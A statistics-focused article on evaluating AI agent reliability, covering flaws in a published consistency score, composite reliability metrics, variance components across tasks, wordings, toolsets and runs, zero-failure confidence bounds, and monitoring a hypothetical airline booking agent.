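Here p is the share of a task's K runs that succeed, and s² is the sample variance of the results, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (A tiny constant, omitted here, stops the formula from dividing by zero when all runs agree.) The sample variance divides the squared deviations by K − 1 instead of K, which is the usual practice when a few observations stand in for a larger population. For results that are all 0 or 1, it works out as

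s² = p(1 − p) × K / (K − 1)

In the consistency formula, p(1 − p) then cancels out, leaving 1 − K / (K − 1). With five runs, this is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 for any mix of successes and failures. The software raised negative scores to 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that split three to two. The score therefore only counted the tasks on which all five runs agreed, although it was meant to vary smoothly.

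Four readers independently noticed the mistake. Princeton attributes it to the factor K / (K − 1), but removing that factor would not have been enough. The fraction would then equal exactly 1, and every mixed result would still score 0. The correction also needed a fixed denominator. The final version of the paper divides by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have, which occurs when half the runs succeed:

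consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The agent that approves three of five refunds now scores 0.04. The corrected score is still strict, since one different result in five lowers it by 0.64. It also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.20, not 0, because some tasks would have lopsided results by chance.

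An agent that always fails scores 1 for outcome consistency, because p is 0 and (−1)² is 1. A weak agent can therefore score higher than a much better one. The lowest-ranked agent on Princeton's leaderboard completes only 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the fifth-ranked agent completes 66.5% and scores 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success to see whether one improves without the other. A developer who wants a single score that rewards both can use pass^k, on which an agent that always fails scores 0.

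### Should one number stand for reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues combine their measures into an overall score:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency averages the scores for outcomes, the steps the agent takes and the resources it uses. Robustness averages the scores for tool faults, changed formats and reworded requests. Predictability is the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and its result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

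A single overall score makes it easy to compare agents and track progress. Rabanser and colleagues use one to show that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while success rates rose much faster. But that trend is less useful to a developer choosing an agent. Prompt robustness makes up only one-ninth of the overall score, so an agent that lost half its successes whenever customers reworded their requests would score less than 0.06 lower.

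Averaging also lets a strength make up for an unrelated weakness. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency (0.55) on Princeton's leaderboard ranks seventh of 15 overall, helped by a robustness score of 0.99. Two other agents have the same overall score, 0.76, but little else in common.

| | Tenth-ranked agent | Eleventh-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 27.6% | 46.7% |
| Consistency | 0.76 | 0.70 |
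| Predictability | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Overall reliability | 0.76 | 0.76 |

An airline that expects many tool faults might value the tenth-ranked agent's robustness, but that agent fails almost three-quarters of its tasks. A buyer can't see this from the overall score, which excludes the success rate by design.

The three parts of the overall score have equal weights, but predictability affects the ranking most because it varies most. It runs from 0.43 to 0.84 across the 15 agents, while consistency and robustness each vary by only 0.15. Differences in the overall score therefore depend mostly on how well agents judge their own success. That ability helps only if the airline's software uses the agent's confidence, for example to send doubtful cases to a person.

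Some parts of the overall score measure qualities that aren't always desirable. An airline agent can look up the booking before or after it searches for flights and reach the same correct end state, but varying the order between runs lowers its consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues agree that more variety can be better in creative work, and they suggest that developers change the weights or leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. This is sensible for a single company, but two companies that choose different weights can no longer compare their overall scores.

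Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would look good on average. An average can also hide a wording that always leads to the wrong booking. Most customers never use that wording, so it barely affects the average, but customers who do use it get the wrong flight every time.

They are also a good reason to measure reliability separately from average success, though some people think this is unnecessary because sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is consistent and robust, but current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks. Even on the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam, where Astra was right 97.8% of the time, its score for getting a whole family right was more than five points lower. These differences don't justify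 averaging different kinds of reliability together, however.

Joint success avoids some of these problems and still gives a single number. It needs no weights, and success on one wording can't make up for failure on another. It is also easy to interpret as the share of tasks on which nothing went wrong. It can't show whether the failures came from the wording or from chance, so an evaluator should report it with the success rate and the spread.

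Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it leaves a limited trial. An airline could add a minimum score for the wording its agent handles worst. The company has to check each score separately, because an agent with an acceptable average can still fall below one of the minimums.

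## How many wordings, toolsets and runs does an estimate need?

An airline can set a minimum success rate for its agent, but a test only estimates the agent's actual rate. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how the airline chose the requests and tools, and on the number of runs.

### The quantity to estimate

The airline wants to know how often the agent will succeed with its own customers and tools. This is an average over every combination of task, wording and toolset that the agent will meet, weighted by how common each one is:

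success in deployment = Σ w(t, j, g) × p(t, j, g)

Here w(t, j, g) is the share of requests that ask for task t in wording j when the agent has toolset g, and p(t, j, g) is its chance of succeeding on those requests.

The weight given to each type of request can change the estimate a lot. Suppose 70% of customers want to change a flight, 25% want to cancel and 5% want a group booking, and the agent succeeds on 95% of the changes, 80% of the cancellations and 40% of the group bookings. Its success rate in deployment is 88.5%. A benchmark with equal numbers of the three would give 71.7%, and more runs would not correct this.

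The target also depends on who is asking. An airline that has chosen a model and a harness needs to know how that pair performs, while a researcher who wants to rank models needs results that hold in other harnesses too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and measured how far a ranking reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the nine benchmarks it studied most closely, rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84. The high scores apply to the order of the pairs, but the airline needs to know its own pair's success rate, and success rates were substantially less reliable on all nine benchmarks.

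### Where the test requests come from

| Source of requests | Main strength | Main weakness | Can it estimate the success rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from logs | Keeps tasks and wordings in their real proportions | Describes past customers | Yes, while customers and tasks stay similar |
| People writing requests for a given situation | Natural variety, with a known correct result | The evaluator chooses the situations | Only with proportions from elsewhere |
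| Rewordings by a language model | Cheap | The wordings share the model's habits | Only if they resemble real requests |
| Deliberate search for bad cases | Finds weaknesses quickly | Says nothing about how common they are | No |

Logged requests are the closest match to what users will send the agent, but someone has to work out the correct end state for each one, often without being able to ask the customer. An airline about to launch its first agent has only the messages customers sent to human staff, and people may write differently to a machine. After the launch, customers may stop asking for things the agent handles badly, so later logs would no longer show those failures.

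A random sample also contains few rare requests. Of 200 messages, only about ten would be group bookings. The airline can instead sample 100 requests of each kind, measure the success rate for each, and average the three rates, weighting each by that kind's real share of requests (70%, 25% and 5%).

An evaluator without logs can describe a booking to several people and ask each to write to the airline about it. The web searches that Penha and colleagues studied suggest that this method produces plenty of variety. Having a language model reword a request costs much less. People should check that each version keeps the original meaning, whether a person or a model wrote it.

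Searching for cases where an agent fails does not measure how often it fails in real use. If an evaluator tries 500 ways of writing a date and ten lead to a wrong booking, the failure rate is not 2%, because it depends on how often users write dates in those ten ways. If the ten phrasings appear in one real message in 1,000, they cause failures in 0.1% of requests, and if they appear in one in 20, they cause failures in 5%. The evaluator can only learn how common they are from the logs. The evaluator should keep these cases out of the main sample, where they would lower the estimated success rate, and run them separately after every update to check that old problems have not returned.

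### Splitting the error into three parts

Even a fair sample contains only some of the possible tasks and wordings. Suppose an evaluator tests T tasks, each in J wordings, with K runs per wording. We can write the result of each run, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, as a sum of four parts:

result = overall success rate + effect of the task + effect of the wording + chance in the run

Each effect is a difference from the average, so it is positive for an easy task and negative for a hard one. If the effects are independent, their variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance.

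The test's average contains T different task effects, and averaging T independent values divides their variance by T. It also contains TJ wording effects, since each task has its own wordings, and TJK runs. The variance of the average is therefore

variance = task / T + wording / (TJ) + run / (TJK)

and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

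An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has pass-or-fail results with a variance of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2). In this example, tasks contribute 0.08 of that variance, wordings 0.04 and runs 0.04. The evaluator has 100 tasks and can run each one up to 20 times.

| Design for each task | Task part | Wording part | Run part | Error for the average | Error for one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 20 runs | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 | 3.5 points | 20 points |
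| 4 wordings, 5 runs each | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 3.0 points | 11 points |
| 20 wordings, 1 run each | 0.0008 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 2.9 points | 6 points |

All three designs use 2,000 runs. Using 20 wordings improves the average only modestly, because most of the remaining error comes from having just 100 tasks. For a single task, such as cancelling a flight, variation between tasks no longer adds error, and the choice of design matters far more. Running one wording 20 times gives a good estimate for that wording but a poor one for cancellation requests in general. The variance is 0.04 + 0.04/20 = 0.042, an error of 20 points. Running 20 wordings once each reduces the variance to 0.04/20 + 0.04/20 = 0.004, an error of 6 points.

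Adding tasks would reduce the error in the average more than adding wordings. Spreading the same 2,000 runs over 400 tasks with five wordings each would give an error of about 1.5 points. But writing a task usually takes more effort than rewording one, because the evaluator has to work out the correct end state, so many evaluators will run out of tasks before they run out of wordings.

### Estimating the components

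For a fixed number of runs per task, using as many wordings as possible always gives the smallest error. It also makes it impossible to tell the effect of wording from chance. The evaluator can solve this with a pilot study that runs several wordings of each task at least twice:

- The run component is the average variance among runs of the same wording.
- The wording component is the average variance among the wording averages within a task, minus run / K.
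- The task component is the variance among the task averages, minus wording / J and run / (JK).

The subtractions are necessary because chance makes averages differ even when the true rates are equal. With few tasks, an estimate can be negative, which usually means the component is too small for the pilot to measure.

Researchers have begun to apply this kind of analysis to agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates differences between tasks from differences between repeated attempts, which can come partly from retry rules, time limits and outside services. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates variation within a configuration from variation between configurations, using only configurations with at least three completed runs. Yagubyan compared models on 19 shared tasks using simpler statistics, but acknowledges that treating the tasks as a random sample would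 have been more appropriate. Yagubyan's data also show that ten runs are not many for judging behaviour on a single task. Scores for how consistently an agent ordered its tool calls correlated at only 0.66 between the two halves of the runs.

An evaluator who only needs the standard error can divide the standard deviation of the task averages by √T, without estimating the components. This gives the same answer because the task averages already include the effects of task, wording and chance. Treating all 2,000 runs as independent would understate the error, giving √(0.16 / 2,000), or 0.9 points, when the true figure is 2.9 to 3.5.

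### How large are the components in practice?

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured how much repeated runs can improve an estimate on a programming benchmark. Depending on the model, 59% to 95% of the variance came from consistent differences between tasks rather than differences between runs of the same task. Even unlimited runs of each task would therefore have reduced the standard error by only about 3% to 23% compared with one run per task.

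Findings on the effect of wording vary much more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in an average score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the instructions. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues in which changes that kept the meaning explained nearly half of the variance in performance. *TREAT* (2025), which tested models on programming tasks, found that scores for reviewing code and detecting vulnerabilities varied with the prompt, while scores for translating code were fairly stable.

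Grading explains some of these differences. Messing left out a fifth version of the MMLU instructions, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter. With that version, many responses were cut off before the model had chosen an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a wording component estimated on another benchmark, or even on the same benchmark with different instructions.

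Other researchers have tried to estimate performance over many prompts without running them all. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) summarises this work. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues proposed different summary scores for different uses, and Polo and colleagues estimated how performance is distributed across prompt templates, including its low end. In 2025, Lior and colleagues studied how many prompts a stable estimate needs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* itself studies how the chance of success on a request, measured across its wordings, varies from one request to the next. For the airline, this would show whether a few requests fail in most wordings or many requests fail in one wording each. Estimating such a chance precisely takes many attempts. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses the share of correct answers among k attempts at one prompt, which becomes more precise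 as k grows. For a prompt with an 80% chance of success, the standard error is about 18 points with five attempts and 9 with 20.

### When every task shares a toolset

The formula so far assumes that each wording belongs to one task. A toolset is different, because a poor description of the booking tool can affect every task that uses it. If the evaluator tests G toolsets, each on all the tasks, the variance gains a fourth part:

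variance = toolset / G + task / T + wording / (TJ) + run / (TJK)

Suppose the success rate varies between toolsets with a standard deviation of 5 points, a variance of 0.0025. With a single toolset, the variance of an estimate from 20 wordings per task rises from 0.00084 to 0.00334, and its standard error from 2.9 to about 5.8 points. More tasks can't bring the standard error below 5 points. Spreading the same runs over five toolsets would lower it to about 3.7 points, if toolsets affect all tasks equally.

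The evaluator can't detect this problem from one toolset's results. If the tools make every task 5 points easier, all the task averages rise by the same amount, so the spread between them stays the same. The calculated 95% interval would still extend about 6 points either side of the estimate, when it should extend about 11.

This matters only if the estimate has to cover toolsets other than the one tested. The toolset is part of the agent and adds no error if the airline will keep using exactly the one it tested. But if the hotel partner's tools change next month, the test covered only one of the toolsets the agent will use with customers.

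Ullrich and colleagues provide evidence that testing agents on a single version of their apps can mislead. They changed the theme or text of all six apps at once, so the change applied to every task, as a new toolset would. For three of the agents, Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation of success across versions was more than twice that of repeated runs in one version. Repeated runs alone would have made these agents look much steadier than they were.

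The harness causes similar errors in published rankings. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, covering 17 models and six harnesses. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. The advantage a model gained from a particular harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When Messing also accounted for this variation and for the choice of tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. τ-bench and SWE-bench originally reported scores without intervals.

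Adding more tasks would do little to make up for differences between harnesses. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. On one benchmark of web tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. However, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are based on limited data about harnesses, since none of the nine benchmarks had more than three. On the web benchmark, the estimated agreement between rankings from two harnesses was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

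Wordings can share an effect too. If one language model writes every rewording in the same hurried style, and the agent handles that style badly, scores fall on all the tasks together. Dividing the wording component by TJ then understates the error. When all the questions share the same prompts, Messing includes a part of the error that shrinks only as the evaluator adds prompts. Messing also tested language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to that average.

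### A statistical test for consistency

The formulas above give the error in an average success rate. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring how well an agent's results agree. Each task is run with the original request and its variants, and its paired agreement is the share of pairs of these runs that have the same result. The benchmark's score is the average paired agreement over its M tasks.

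A score of this kind, which averages a comparison over all pairs in a sample, is a U-statistic. On average it equals the true rate of agreement between two new results. The comparison can be something other than pass or fail, such as the similarity in meaning of two answers. The standard error is again simple to calculate:

standard error = standard deviation of the task scores / √M

With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.03.

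Raj and colleagues also test whether the agent is perfectly consistent (a true score of 1) by subtracting 1 from the average score and dividing by the standard error. This test is of little use for pass-or-fail results, since one disagreement is enough to prove that an agent isn't perfectly consistent. If the agent is perfectly consistent, every task scores exactly 1, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. An agent that varies between identical runs would also fail the test, so failing it doesn't show that wording caused the inconsistency.

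Their test for sequences of tool calls avoids the last problem. It needs at least two runs of the original request and two of the variants, and it calculates

difference = similarity among originals + similarity among variants − 2 × similarity between the two groups

where each similarity is an average over pairs of runs. If the change has no effect, runs from different groups are as similar as runs from the same group, and the difference is zero on average. An evaluator can use the same formula for success and failure, counting two equal results as 1 and two different ones as 0. The difference then works out as 2(p − q)², where p and q are the success rates in the two wordings. It is 0.32 for an agent that falls from 90% to 50%, and zero for an erratic agent that succeeds 75% of the time in both.

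Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini in the Codex harness and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands on programming, data and tool-calling tasks, running each prompt three times. Agreement between results was mostly 0.75 to 0.90 when they changed the wording, and fell further when they changed the environment. One environment change made the agent fetch the description of a programming problem through an MCP server instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi-K2's success rate then fell to 25.3%, but the standard error was 16.5 points, so the size of that fall is very uncertain.

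The largest drop came when Kimi-K2 had to write tool calls in XML instead of JSON and succeeded on only 0.1% of the tasks. Raj and colleagues blame malformed XML, but in the log they print as an example, the agent repeatedly called a file-editing tool without one of its required parameters until it ran out of time. At least in that run, the failure may come from how this model works with this harness. Some of the rewordings are also flawed. One changed a request for the colour codes of navy, purple and maroon to one for navy blue, purple and burgundy, so a correct answer to the new request would not match the original answer.

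Raj and colleagues suggest splitting a fixed number of runs into roughly equal numbers of tasks and variants when nothing is known about the variance. With 2,000 runs, that would be about 45 tasks with 45 variants each. This may suit a study of consistency, but it estimates the success rate in the airline example poorly. The standard error would be about 4.3 points, compared with 2.9 for 100 tasks with 20 wordings each, because the tasks differ so much from one another. They agree that the best split depends on how much tasks differ, which has to be measured in a pilot.

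### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the agent completes 300 runs without a single failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean test 5% of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

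The runs have to be independent draws from the requests that customers will send. Suppose the evaluator used 30 wordings ten times each, and the wording alone decides whether the agent succeeds. The nine repeats of each wording add no information, so the test counts as 30 successes, not 300. The bound rises to 9.5%, which means almost one customer in ten could use a wording that always fails.

Most agents fall between these extremes. A common approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent runs by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per wording and ρ is the correlation between results from the same wording. With ten runs per wording and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5%. The evaluator has to get the correlation from a pilot or a harder test, because if every run succeeds, the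 evaluator can't tell whether wording matters.

The same reasoning applies to toolsets. If all 300 runs used one toolset, the evaluator has seen only one toolset work, so n = 1. The formula can then only rule out that more than 95% of toolsets would break the agent, which doesn't help an airline that expects its tools to change.

Confirming a low failure rate also takes a very large test. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that an agent meets this target would take about three billion hours without such an error, so for the most serious failures an airline also has to limit what the agent can do.

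### What to report

A report should state which requests and tools its success rate applies to. The airline's result might read: "We sampled 100 tasks from October's requests and ran each task once in each of 20 wordings written by customers. The agent succeeded in 80% of runs, with a 95% interval of 74% to 86%. All runs used the toolset of 3 November, and the interval does not cover later changes to the tools." The report should also name the model version and the harness, and describe how the evaluator chose the tasks and wordings.

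If an interval reflects only repeated runs of the same tasks, evaluators should say so. Messing notes that OpenAI does this in its system cards, warning that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". If evaluators publish the result of every run, labelled with its task, wording and toolset, readers can calculate the components themselves.

### When to retest

The airline should retest whenever it changes the model, the harness, its instructions or the tools. Providers can change tools without notice, so the airline also needs to compare each tool list with a saved copy, ideally every day. This comparison won't catch a tool that behaves differently while its description stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating evaluations over time to catch agents that get worse as their surroundings change.

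A retest can be more precise than the original estimate, because the old and new versions can attempt the same tasks in the same wordings. If an update has no effect, the effects of task and wording cancel out and the two results differ only by chance. With 100 tasks in 20 wordings, run once by each version, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.04 / 2,000), or about 0.6 points. A fall of two points would be clear evidence of harm, even though the success rate is uncertain by almost three points. With five wordings per task, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect a fall of four points.

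If the airline reuses the same requests, developers who fix the agent's failures on them will raise its score without necessarily helping customers who write differently. The airline can avoid this by keeping some requests hidden from its developers and regularly adding new ones from its logs.

### Monitoring live use

Live use tests the agent on the real mix of requests and tools, but the correct result is usually unknown. The software around the agent can count rejected tool calls, timeouts and unusually long runs, which should reveal a renamed parameter quickly. These counts won't reveal that the agent booked 3 June instead of 6 March if every call succeeded. Some customers report such mistakes, but many notice late or never write.

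People therefore need to check a random sample of finished requests against the bookings. Suppose staff check 50 a day, the agent normally fails on 2% of requests, and the airline investigates whenever staff find at least four failures in a day. If the agent's failure rate stayed at 2%, chance alone would lead to an investigation about once every 56 days. If a changed tool raised the rate to 10%, staff would find at least four failures on 75% of days and have a 94% chance of doing so within two days. A rise from 2% to 3% would take much longer to detect.

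A random sample will contain few rare requests, so staff should check extra requests of the kinds that could do the most harm, such as cancellations. When they calculate the overall failure rate, they should weight these requests by their share of all requests. They can add each confirmed failure to the set of known bad cases.

### How reliable does the agent have to be?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent acting alone should meet a higher standard than one whose work a person checks. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They think human review helps explain why so many programmers adopted coding assistants that make mistakes.

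The more mistakes a reviewer catches, the fewer test runs are needed. Suppose the airline will accept a wrong booking for one request in 200, or 0.5%. Without review, the airline would need about 600 independent successes to show that the agent meets this standard. If staff check every booking and catch 90% of the mistakes, the agent itself can fail on up to 5% of requests, and about 60 successes are enough.

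The airline also has to measure whether staff catch 90% of mistakes. Staff who approve hundreds of correct bookings a day may stop reading them closely, and a booking for the wrong date looks much like a correct one. The airline could measure how many mistakes staff catch by adding a few deliberate ones to the bookings awaiting approval. If staff catch only half, the agent can fail on no more than 1% of requests, and the airline needs about 300 successes instead of 60.
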